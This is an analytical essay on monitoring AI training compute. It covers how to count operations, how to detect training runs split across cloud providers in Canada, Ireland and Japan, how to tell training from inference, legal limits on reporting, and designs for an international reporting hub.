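Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100, but averages 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The job uses 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million operations, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵.

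A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. A report should therefore state which format the provider assumed.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider either assume a typical value for the share of peak performance used or estimate it from counters on the chips, power use or the traffic between machines. The counters are harder for the provider to read when a customer rents a bare machine and installs all the software on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside the chip that would track its activity directly.

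Different assumptions can lead to very different totals. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. Authorities in different countries could safely add up their figures only if they used the same assumptions or also shared the underlying chip counts and hours.

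The developer's description of the model can be compared with the amount of computing billed. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 10²⁶ operations. If the developer describes a much smaller model than the billed computing could have trained, the chips may also have been used for something else.

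### One run, three providers

Suppose that states limit any training run to 10²⁶ operations. A developer rents 10,000 chips for the same 100 days from each of three providers, in Canada, Ireland and Japan, using a different company for each rental. Each provider counts about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if a provider assumed that its chips ran at their peak throughout, it would get only 8.6 × 10²⁵ and could honestly conclude that its customer had kept to the limit. The three jobs together use about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the limit.

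The authorities could find the link if the providers reported these fields:

| Field | Canada | Ireland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Northfield | Quill | Tarn |
| Verified ultimate owner | Orrin Holdings | Orrin Holdings | Orrin Holdings |
| Source of payment | Orrin's bank account | Orrin's bank account | Orrin's bank account |
| Dates | 1 March to 8 June | 1 March to 8 June | 1 March to 8 June |
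| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |

The verified owner is the most useful field in the report, while the customers' names reveal nothing. Authorities could use private matching to compare owners without exchanging their full lists. But the developer might put a stand-in's name on the documents, as the organisers of the furniture fraud did with the student's.

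The source of payment is harder to disguise. At $2 per chip per hour, each job costs $48 million, more than a stand-in could plausibly have. If the payments came from three different accounts, an FIU might be able to trace them to a single one.

Matching dates and volumes prove little by themselves, but they can narrow the search because very few customers worldwide rent 10,000 chips for the same 100 days.

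Cash deposits that a customer splits among several banks are much harder to connect than parts of a training run split among several compute providers, because many people deposit a few thousand dollars on any given day and each transaction takes only minutes. A training run lasts for months, so an authority might find the link before the run ends.

Unlike piles of cash, the parts of a training run also have to exchange data. A full copy of a model with a trillion two-byte parameters is 2 terabytes. If the three sites synchronised every 38 minutes, as INTELLECT-1's did, each would send out about 7,600 terabytes in 100 days. The developer could compress the data or send it less often, but providers already meter outgoing traffic, and some charge for it.

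The combined reports would justify an inspection, but they would not prove a violation. If the chips achieved 38% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the three jobs would total 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just within the limit. Orrin might also have trained three separate models.

### Reporting well below the limit

To add up the parts of a split run, an authority needs reports on jobs far smaller than the limit. Seferis and Fist propose that, if the limit is 10²⁶ operations, providers report possible training jobs of about 10²⁴ operations or more. Each provider in the example would reach the reporting threshold within three days.

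The authority would then add up each verified customer's jobs over every possible period. It would count jobs that ran one after another, since a developer can move a half-trained model from one provider to the next. It would also combine jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a total exceeded the limit, the authority would inspect the customer.

Seferis and Fist add a check on the rate of computation. They would set the permitted rate so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a leading model, by which time other developers would have moved ahead. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years requires about 10¹⁸ per second. Each provider in the example supplies 4 × 10¹⁸, so each would notice its own customer without knowing about the other two. But about 2,600 of these chips are enough to exceed the rate, so the check would also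 flag many customers whose total operations are far below the limit.

The scheme assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they all report to each other or to one body. Seferis and Fist consider the last condition mainly a political problem. They conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they base this on assumptions about what providers can measure and have not tested the method on real customer records. They also note that it could fail if developers learn to train the parts of a leading model almost independently and combine them at the end, because there may then be too little traffic between the sites to connect them.

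### Telling training from other work

A company that uses 10,000 chips to answer its customers' questions with a finished model, which is called inference, has not broken a limit on training. A provider can use several kinds of information to distinguish inference from training. Heim and colleagues compiled a list of them from privacy policies and conversations with cloud companies.

| Information | Do providers have it? | What it can show |
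|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Whether a large training run was possible |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the machines work together in a pattern typical of training |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Steady use suggests training; inference usually varies |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the customer is doing, in detail |

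During a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and normally have little contact with the internet. Inference tends to rise and fall with the number of users. The difference in power use may be small, however, so a provider would need to combine several signs to tell the two apart. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) simulates data centres to study electricity grids, and in its simulations average power was 98.7% of the peak for training and 92.3% for inference.

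Early tests of such methods were encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite software that used records from an MIT computing cluster to tell apart AI jobs with ten different model designs, with 95% accuracy. They warn that researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

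Rahman and Tajdari tested the distinction more directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They ran 162 kinds of job on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine physical readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Without using the code or data, their software distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training.

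That 3% could lead providers to flag many jobs wrongly. Suppose they check 1,100 large jobs, of which 100 are training. The software would correctly flag 99 of the training jobs, but also about 31 others, so nearly a quarter of the flagged jobs would not be training. Providers might do better than this, because the error rates are for 30-second samples and they would have months of readings. But if the software misclassifies a customer's normal work, more readings of the same work may not help.

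A developer who wants to avoid a report may also disguise the job. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise. Their software was right 95.2% of the time on average for disguises that were new to it, but only 43% to 87% of the time when the designers of the disguise had studied an earlier version of the software. It did much better on jobs that used several chips, detecting at least 99.6% of the training. But the largest tests used only eight chips, and a leading training run uses thousands of times as many.

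Disguising training is expensive because training on a piece of text takes about three times as many operations as just processing it. A developer can spread out the extra operations or mix them with other work, but cannot train the model without them. Both methods make training less efficient, and even a modest loss of efficiency is expensive at the scale of a leading model.

A more direct test would check whether the model's parameters are changing, because training constantly alters them and inference leaves them unchanged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developing a way to monitor such changes in a chip's memory would take up to three years.

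Providers may not need to be certain that a job is training before they report it. Seferis and Fist would have them report any job large enough, fast enough or closely enough connected to be training, and leave inspectors to determine whether it is. Adding other activity to disguise a job would not reduce the computing that the training requires, so the job would still exceed the thresholds. This approach would miss little, but would also send the authority reports on many large inference customers.

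### Grounds for suspicion

A duty to report suspicious computing would have no fixed threshold to stay below. Besides the warning signs that Egan and Heim proposed, such as unclear funding, plausible grounds include:

- The customer says it is running a finished model for users, but its chips work at a constant rate and have little contact with the internet.
- The job regularly exchanges large amounts of data with machines at another provider.
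- A new company with no known product spends tens of millions of dollars.
- The customer has broken reporting rules before.
- An advanced model appears that nobody reported training, and the customer's records fit the likely dates.

All of these can have innocent explanations. A company may exchange data with a second provider because it keeps backups there, and investors give new AI companies large sums. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to explain or document what they are doing, as banks do with unusual payments. They also propose asking customers to declare the purpose of a large job in advance, so that the provider can compare the declaration with the chip activity.

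Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect customers' privacy, providers could keep the detailed measurements to themselves and tell the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would not catch a well-organised split run. In the example, the Canadian provider sees a paying customer running a large but permitted job and has no reason to suspect anything. An authority would therefore need brief factual reports on all large jobs and fuller reports on the few that look suspicious.

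### Companies that own their chips, and resellers

A developer with its own data centres, such as Google or Meta, could leave a training run out of its reports or describe it as inference. The software test would be little help, because the developer controls the machines and could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would work in this case only with hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

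Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and a register of who buys advanced chips. An authority could use the register to compare the number of chips a company owns with the number it reports. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies with close ties to their provider, since the company and the provider both profit from rapid progress and might agree on a false report.

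Electricity use is another check. Heim and colleagues mention an EU directive that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their installed power, energy use and data traffic. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10,000 chips will draw 14 megawatts, or 28 times that threshold. A company could hardly hide a facility of this size from its electricity supplier, but the supplier would not know whether the chips were training a model.

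A large cloud company that sells through resellers may not know who finally uses its chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. If the government issued rules under the act, cloud companies would have to check both buyers and end users, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026).

Even if everyone reported honestly, an authority might count the same chips twice. Suppose a customer performs 6 × 10²⁵ operations through a reseller, and both the reseller and the large cloud company report the job. The customer would appear to have performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and broken the limit. Each report should therefore identify the data centre and show who supplied the chips to whom.

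### Better methods and later training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the amount needed falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year. That is slightly less than one provider supplies in the example, so the developer would no longer have to split the run.

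To keep restricting the same capabilities, governments would have to lower the limit by about two thirds every year, and the reporting threshold along with it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) say in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. However, each reduction would bring in more companies, including some with no interest in building the most advanced models.

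A single total also hides differences between stages of training. In pre-training, a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers then train many models to solve problems step by step by reinforcing successful attempts. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models from 2024. The reasoning model o1 did much better than GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests after extra training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

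A report should give the compute for each training stage separately and record whether the customer started from an existing model. Suppose the developer in the example finishes pre-training and takes the model to a fourth provider for 10²⁵ operations of reasoning training. The fourth provider sees a medium-sized job, although this may be the stage that makes the model dangerous. The provider would have to ask the customer whether the job started from an existing model, because it cannot see the model.

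Reasoning training may also be harder to recognise. The model spends much of the time producing attempted answers, which looks like inference to the provider, and the developer updates the model only at intervals.

Ordinary inference is growing too. It still uses a minority of the energy for AI computing, but *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) expects it eventually to rival or exceed training. This would cause more false alarms. If providers checked 3,000 large inference jobs instead of 1,000, a 3% error rate would produce about 92 false alarms alongside the 99 correct ones.

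### How many reports to expect

If companies had to report only runs above 10²⁶ operations, an authority would receive just 30 to 120 reports a year. This estimate assumes that 30 companies worldwide now train such models, twice the US Commerce Department's highest estimate for its September 2024 draft, and that each trains between one and four a year.

A threshold of 10²⁴ would produce many more reports. A customer with 1,000 of the chips in the example would reach it in 29 days, for about $1.4 million. Smaller runs outnumber large ones, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. If each tenfold reduction in size brings three to ten times as many runs, the authority would receive between 270 and 12,000 reports a year. A few thousand seems a reasonable guess, not counting inference jobs that providers mistake for training.

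The world's supply of chips limits the number of reports. A million chips running all year at the speed in the example carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, enough for roughly 13,000 jobs of 10²⁴ operations each. If the world had 20 million such chips and used them only for jobs of the smallest reportable size, there would be about 250,000 reports a year. FinCEN receives about 19 times as many suspicious activity reports annually.

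At 5,000 reports a year, the authority would have to read about 20 each working day, which a few dozen analysts could do thoroughly. It would be more likely to run short of people who can inspect a data centre than of people to read reports.

### Usage figures and encrypted content under US law

Most of the largest cloud companies are American, so US constitutional law would affect what many compute reports could contain. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology), Lu (2025) makes the main distinction between figures about a customer's usage and content the customer has encrypted.

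The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, the amendment generally does not cover information that someone has voluntarily given to a company. In 1979, for example, the Supreme Court allowed the police to obtain the numbers a suspect had dialled, because the phone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat the number of chips, hours of use and payment details in much the same way.

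Customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can encrypt their training data and models and keep the key. They can also pay for services that hide the data from the provider even while the chips process it. Lu compares this to locking papers in a briefcase and argues that the government would probably need a warrant to obtain the data and models. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees that encryption creates a Fourth Amendment right. He compares it to writing in a code or a foreign language, which the amendment has not traditionally protected.

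A more recent U.S. Supreme Court ruling, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), supports the distinction. The majority held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. The vote was 6–3, according to *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026). The Court likened the history to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them, and contrasted it with phone numbers and bank records. The case concerned a person's movements, not a company's computing, but a customer's training data seems closer to emails and documents, and a compute bill closer to bank records.

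The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a cloud company can normally look for misuse of its own services. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse images they find, but not to look for them. Several appeals courts have held that platforms that choose to look are not government agents. Lu thinks the January 2024 draft rule on cloud companies would have passed the same test, because it covered only training runs the company knew about. A law that made companies search customers' data for dangerous projects might not pass it.

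A duty to run software like Rahman and Tajdari's on every large customer would fall in between. The government would be ordering companies to monitor people, which counts against the duty. But the software would use only physical readings, many of which companies already collect to maintain their machines, and the readings probably have little constitutional protection.

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose commercial information that is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu expects this to cover reports of how much compute a customer used and on which dates. A judgement about whether an AI model could help hackers is partly opinion, so courts might apply a stricter test to a duty to report it. A duty to report suspicion would be legally safer if it listed observable facts, such as a mismatch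 between the customer's declaration and its use of the chips.

Lu also argues that the government could not require cloud companies to build a way around their own encryption. Some courts have recognised computer code as a form of speech, and the requirement would force a company that had promised its customers privacy to write code that broke the promise. Other scholars reply that code that only performs a function is not speech. The courts nearly had to decide the question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's phone, but the FBI got into the phone another way.

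Lu therefore recommends that governments ask only for objective usage figures, and accepts that this would tell them less about the risks. Some chips have a protected area that can help customers prove more about a job, such as which safety test they ran, without revealing their code or data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully tested this method in commercial use.

Privacy law would be a further obstacle to reports about European customers. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes if American companies have to report on customers abroad. The names of a company's owners are personal data, unlike the number of chips it rents, and the authorities would need those names to connect Northfield, Quill and Tarn.

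## What would an international hub for compute reports need?

Canada, Ireland and Japan could each hold an accurate report on their part of Orrin's training run and still miss the breach, because none of them sees the total compute. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international bodies that might solve this problem, borrowing ideas from financial regulation, nuclear inspection and export control.

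### Proposals for an international body

Egan and Heim took the FATF as their model. They wanted the United States and countries that host many data centres to agree on matching customer checks. The United States would then help set up an intergovernmental organisation to align standards and share information about risks. Allison and Triolo preferred reports to go to national governments, which would then share some of them. This is closer to the Egmont Group.

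At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, called for an international reporting regime covering both developers and compute providers. He argued that this would help detect attempts to avoid domestic regulation, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024).

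Others propose a central register. *Enhancing global AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that the owners of large computing clusters tell a Global Compute Registry when part of a cluster changes hands. They would also verify users' identities and report who they gave access to and what those users wanted to do. A version from the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian think-tank, adds an annual report on how much compute the world has and how fast it is growing.

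*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register that would start with the chip factories. Manufacturers would report how many advanced chips they made and who bought them, and a second record would track each chip's changes of ownership. The paper compares the register to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate controls on nuclear goods. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, would put an international non-profit organisation in charge of a similar register.

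A register that lists only chips and their owners would miss Orrin, because Orrin rents all its chips. It could still help find undeclared data centres, which is the aim of another LessWrong post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*. The author mentions acquaintances in Ukraine who built a tool to search public procurement records, hoping to estimate the country's computing capacity.

### Three designs for detecting a split run

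Suppose all three countries require a report within 15 days of a job reaching 10²⁴ operations. Orrin's three companies start on 1 March and each reaches the threshold on 3 March, so the national units have their reports by 18 March. The combined run will pass the limit of 10²⁶ on 5 June, which leaves the authorities 11 weeks to notice it.

**Requests between national units.** Canada's unit sees that Northfield plans to use 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the limit. Under rules like the Egmont Group's, it could not ask every other member about Northfield just in case. It would need a clue, such as heavy data traffic between Northfield's machines and data centres in Ireland and Japan, and without one it would probably never ask. If it found such a clue and wrote to both countries on 1 April, it could expect at least an interim answer by mid-May.

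A forwarding rule would make this design much stronger. FIUs in the EU must already forward reports that concern another member state. Each compute unit could similarly be required to send its reports to the unit in the country where the customer's ultimate owner is registered. If Orrin Holdings were registered in Australia, Australia's unit would have all three reports by late March. The rule would fail if Orrin's home country had not joined the hub, or if it supported the run.

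With a **central register**, the three units send their reports to one database, which adds up the planned operations for each owner. It could raise the alarm on 19 March. If Orrin had used three stand-ins, an analyst might still notice that three new companies had each rented 10,000 chips for the same dates. But a hacker or a dishonest employee could steal details of the largest AI projects in every member country.

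**Private matching.** The units compare scrambled lists of owners each week, so by 25 March Canada knows that Ireland and Japan also have reports on Orrin. This proves little, because many honest companies rent chips in several countries. The units still need the total, which they can calculate without showing each other their figures. In units of 10²³ operations, each has a figure of 346 and the limit is 1,000:

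1. Canada picks a secret random number, say 5,000, adds its 346 and sends 5,346 to Ireland.
2. Ireland adds its 346 and sends 5,692 to Japan.
3. Japan adds its 346 and sends 6,038 back to Canada.
4. Canada subtracts 5,000 and gets 1,038, which is above the limit.

Ireland cannot tell how much of the 5,346 is Canada's real figure, and Japan has the same problem with the 5,692. But if Canada and Japan compared their messages, they could work out Ireland's figure. Rival states would therefore want a more secure version of the method.

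Private matching also protects compute customers less well than bank customers, because there are so few compute customers. Suppose a unit sends out a filter that gives one false match in 1,000. Another member could test the names of 2,000 known AI companies and would find every one that was on the unit's list, along with about two that were not. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection for sharing between providers. In an interactive version, the party holding the list takes part in each comparison and can limit how many names the other party tests.

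| Design | What it detects | Earliest warning | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests between units | A split run, if something gives a unit reason to ask | Mid-May, or late March with a forwarding rule | One country's reports and its letters to other units |
| Central register | Jobs with the same owner, and suspicious patterns among different owners | 19 March | Every reported job in all member countries |
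| Private matching | Jobs with the same verified owner | Late March or early April | A list that a thief can test for known names, without the amounts |

All three designs can give a warning before 5 June, so speed matters less here than whether the design detects the run. Speed would matter more for later stages of training, because 10,000 chips can finish a job of 10²⁵ operations in only 29 days, and an answer after six weeks would come too late.

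A compromise might work better than any of the three. The hub could store a code for each owner and the date and planned operations of each job, but no names. National units would produce the codes with a secret key that the hub did not have. The hub would add up the jobs under each code and alert the units concerned, which could then exchange names. Someone who stole the hub's data would learn the sizes and dates of the jobs and might guess who was behind the largest. They would also have to steal the key from one of the units to test names against the codes.

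### Ten requirements

Whichever design governments chose, they would need most of the following. "Borrowed" means that a hub could copy the financial arrangement almost unchanged.

| Requirement | Closest financial precedent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of what is reportable | The FATF's standard for suspicion reports | New |
| A national unit with power to ask for more | The FATF's standard for FIUs | Borrowed |
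| Cover for in-house data centres | None | New |
| Limits on use | Prior consent in the Egmont Group | Adapted |
| A secure channel | The Egmont Secure Web | Borrowed |
| A test for admission and suspension | The Egmont Charter | Adapted |
| Feedback to firms | Advice to banks through partnerships | Borrowed |
| A standing group with AI and cloud firms | JMLIT | Adapted |
| Funding | Egmont contributions and the UK levy | Adapted |
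| An authority able to act | Police and prosecutors | New |

### What to report, and to whom

FIUs can cooperate even though their countries set different reporting thresholds, because they mostly exchange information about particular people. A compute hub has to add up quantities, so its members would need a common way to count operations.

They would also have to decide whether experiments count. Egan and Heim note that developers try out many versions of a model, so a project may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run. If Orrin's 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations included experiments, the run that produced its model might have taken only 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁵. A limit on single runs would require reports that separate experiments from the final run, and a provider cannot separate them without the customer's help. A limit on a developer's total compute over a year would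 be easier to check, but it would restrict research as well as training.

Each country would need a unit that could demand more information from providers, including on behalf of a foreign counterpart. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) stresses that transaction data alone cannot definitively identify a financial crime, and the same is probably true of compute records. Canada's analysts would want to see Northfield's contract and data traffic and to question its directors.

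### Companies that report on themselves

The biggest gap in the comparison with banks is in-house data centres, because no outside provider can report on them. Kaye reports in *Britain must shape AI future* that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier. The companies rent out some of it and use the rest themselves. The United Nations advisers accept self-reporting as one source of information but say it cannot replace external checks.

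A chip register could expose undeclared chips, but not a training run that a company described as inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add data-centre audits that compare the chips' declared use with the operating records.

### Rules for using and protecting reports

A hub could copy the Egmont Group's prior-consent rule, but it would need stricter limits on how reports are used. A government that received a report about a foreign AI company might want to show it to its trade ministry, its armed forces or a domestic competitor. The agreement should prohibit such uses, because a sending country under diplomatic pressure might find it hard to refuse each request for consent.

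Compute reports can also serve conflicting purposes. Egan and Heim's scheme is partly a tool of US export controls, and its warning signs include strong links to a "country of concern". China would have little reason to join a hub whose reports helped the US cut off Chinese customers. A government could run an export-control scheme and also report to the hub, but it would have to keep the hub's data out of its export-control work and convince others that it did.

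The secure channel is a simpler problem, because the Egmont Group has run one since 1997 and a compute hub would carry far less traffic. Rival states would want to check the software for hidden access, so the hub's members could make it open source, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for security hardware.

Like the Egmont Group, the hub could check before admitting a unit that it has legal power to collect reports, keeps them secure and chooses its own cases. It might also send the applicant a few invented reports to see how it handles them. Suspending a member would be harder, because although the Egmont Group could suspend Russia's unit and carry on, a hub that suspended China or the United States would lose reports on much of the activity it was meant to watch. The hub would also need milder measures, such as withholding particular kinds of report from a member until it had corrected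 a fault.

### Working with firms, and paying for it

Banks get little feedback on their reports, but a compute unit that received only a few thousand a year could answer every one. If a provider had mistaken an inference job for training, for instance, the unit could tell it so, and the provider could then improve its software. The unit should be careful about revealing more, because some cloud companies compete with their own customers.

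A standing group would help governments follow changes in how developers train models. The OECD's *AI Compute* describes an existing expert group that helps governments measure how much AI compute their countries have. Its members include officials, cloud companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. The group does not deal with individual customers, but it could be a starting point for work on shared definitions.

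Discussing particular customers, as JMLIT does, would be more delicate. US competition authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim hope a compute scheme could get similar treatment. But a company such as Google rents out chips and also trains its own models, so it might be a member of the group while the authorities were investigating it. Cases would have to go to smaller teams that excluded any firm with an interest in the outcome.

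The hub would be cheap compared with the computing it monitored. Egan and Heim cite a 2024 budget of $229 million for FinCEN, with funding for 350 staff, or about $650,000 per post. At that rate, a national compute unit with 50 staff would cost $33 million a year, less than the $48 million that Orrin pays for one of its three jobs. Inspections would cost extra. Governments could raise the money through a levy on providers, but a few companies would pay most of it and might gain influence over the unit. If contributions to the international hub were based on each country's compute, the United States and China would pay for almost everything, so a cap like the Egmont Group's would be useful.

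### Someone who can stop the run

An FIU can pass a case to the police because money laundering is a crime in its country. No general limit on training compute appears to be in force anywhere, so Canada's unit might find Orrin's run and have no authority to refer it to. Each member would need a law that banned runs above the limit and gave an authority the power to halt them.

One country acting alone could keep a split run below the limit. If Canada ordered its provider to switch off Northfield's chips at the end of 15 May, and the other two jobs continued to 8 June, the total would be about 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the limit. But Orrin could rent replacement chips in a country outside the hub, so members would have to act together or warn other governments quickly.

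Al Ramiah and colleagues would also build enforcement into the chips. Each chip would be licensed for a fixed number of operations, then shut down or slow severely unless the authority issued a new licence. They think developers could deliver a version through software updates within a year, though a well-funded company might tamper with it. A version built into the hardware would be safer but take longer. Either version would give the licence issuer great power over the AI industry, and rival states would find it hard to agree on who that should be.

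### When the forbidden run belongs to a state

Nearly all governments condemn money laundering, at least in public, but a forbidden training run might be a government's own project, or that of a national company it wants to succeed. If Japan's government secretly backed Orrin, Japan's unit could describe Tarn's job as inference, and Canada could not check this from its own records.

This objection is weaker when a run is split across borders. Canada and Ireland would still have reports totalling 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to raise questions about what else Orrin was doing. FIUs face a similar problem when the money launderer is a government minister, but they remain useful against everyone else. Trager's aim of detecting companies that evade domestic rules does not require governments to incriminate themselves.

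The objection is much stronger against using a hub to enforce a treaty between rivals. A government that trains a model in its own data centres, with its own staff, leaves nothing for a foreign unit to match. Other countries would need inspectors or intelligence services to detect the training.

### Commercial and military secrets

Even a short report can reveal sensitive information. A competitor who learned that Orrin was using 30,000 chips until 8 June could estimate when its next model would appear and how large it would be. A foreign army could learn much the same about a defence ministry's AI project. Bank records are sensitive too, but few would help one state prepare for a conflict with another.

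Replacing names with codes and strictly limiting how the reports are used would reduce these risks but not eliminate them. Governments would probably insist on exempting military sites, which could then be used for forbidden runs. A narrower exemption might let a defence ministry report the total compute at a site without describing the projects there.

States have accepted intrusive checks on sensitive industries before. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, 193 countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member request a surprise inspection of a site in another country. But those countries had agreed to give up chemical weapons entirely, and governments that want the best possible military AI will be more reluctant to reveal their progress to each other.

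### Agreements with a few large companies

Perhaps governments don't need a hub. Belfield argues that international governance can focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and governments could sign an agreement with each. Some company heads might be willing, since the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global cooperation at the UN in September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

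Direct agreements would be a sensible start, because they would be quicker to negotiate and could cover most of the world's compute. But if five companies control 70% of it, a developer that wanted to avoid attention would use the other 30%, from providers that hadn't signed an agreement. In a world with 20 million chips like those in the example, that 30% is 6 million chips, enough for 200 runs of Orrin's size at the same time.

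A voluntary agreement also depends on companies continuing to honour it when a competitor does not. If companies reported under national law, one that stopped could face a penalty, and a new provider would have to report from its first day.

### A hub without China or the United States

China and the United States have roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, so a hub without them would miss most of what leading developers do. The Istituto Affari Internazionali considers cohesive international action impossible without major countries outside the G7, such as China.

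A smaller hub could still catch some serious violations. Assuming the same 20 million chips, the other countries would have 2 million, enough for about 250 runs of 10²⁶ operations a year. A country's laws also apply to data centres on its territory, whoever owns them. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that Europe had about a quarter of the world's data centres, and that American companies owned most of the large ones worldwide. Ireland could require an American cloud company to report on its Irish data centre even if the United States didn't join the hub, although the United States might retaliate.

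China and the United States have begun talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Shortly before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

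Neither government has publicly promised to exchange compute records. If they ever do, they may prefer a private channel between them to an organisation with many members. Other countries could then struggle to learn whether either was keeping to a limit.

### Inspection on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can detect violations that a government wants to hide. As Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, its inspectors visit nuclear sites, install cameras, study satellite images and take samples to look for traces of undeclared material. They also compare each country's records of its nuclear material with what they find. With such methods, the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and exposed undeclared Iranian facilities in the early 2000s.

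Chips might be easier to track than nuclear material in some respects. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The United Nations advisers say a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Computation is harder to inspect than uranium, though. It leaves no physical residue to sample, and the same chips can be used to train a model one week and to serve customers the next. Factories make millions of AI chips a year, most of them for ordinary commercial use. An inspector who arrived after a training run had finished would have to rely on logs, which the company might have altered.

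Inspectors would also need to know where to look. If they visited the Canadian data centre, they would find 10,000 chips running a permitted job and would have no reason to connect it with the sites in Ireland or Japan. Reporting and inspection would work best together, because inspectors could use the reports to find all three sites and then check on their visits whether the reports were true.

Neither can force a powerful state to comply. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but this did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues nevertheless regard the nuclear regime as the most successful precedent. The regime offers countries access to civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting controls. A compute agreement could offer access to advanced chips, and Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could withhold chips from countries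 that refused to take part.

### Emergency-response teams and national AI institutes

Computer emergency response teams help organisations deal with cyberattacks and software flaws. The first began work in the United States in 1988, after a self-copying program spread across the early internet. Teams in many countries now warn each other, and label each warning to show who the recipient may share it with. They can warn each other quickly because they mostly share technical facts and victims usually want help.

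A network of this kind would suit AI incidents, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers. The channel that China and the United States agreed on in September may serve a similar purpose. The network would not suit the search for hidden training runs, because Orrin does not want to call for help.

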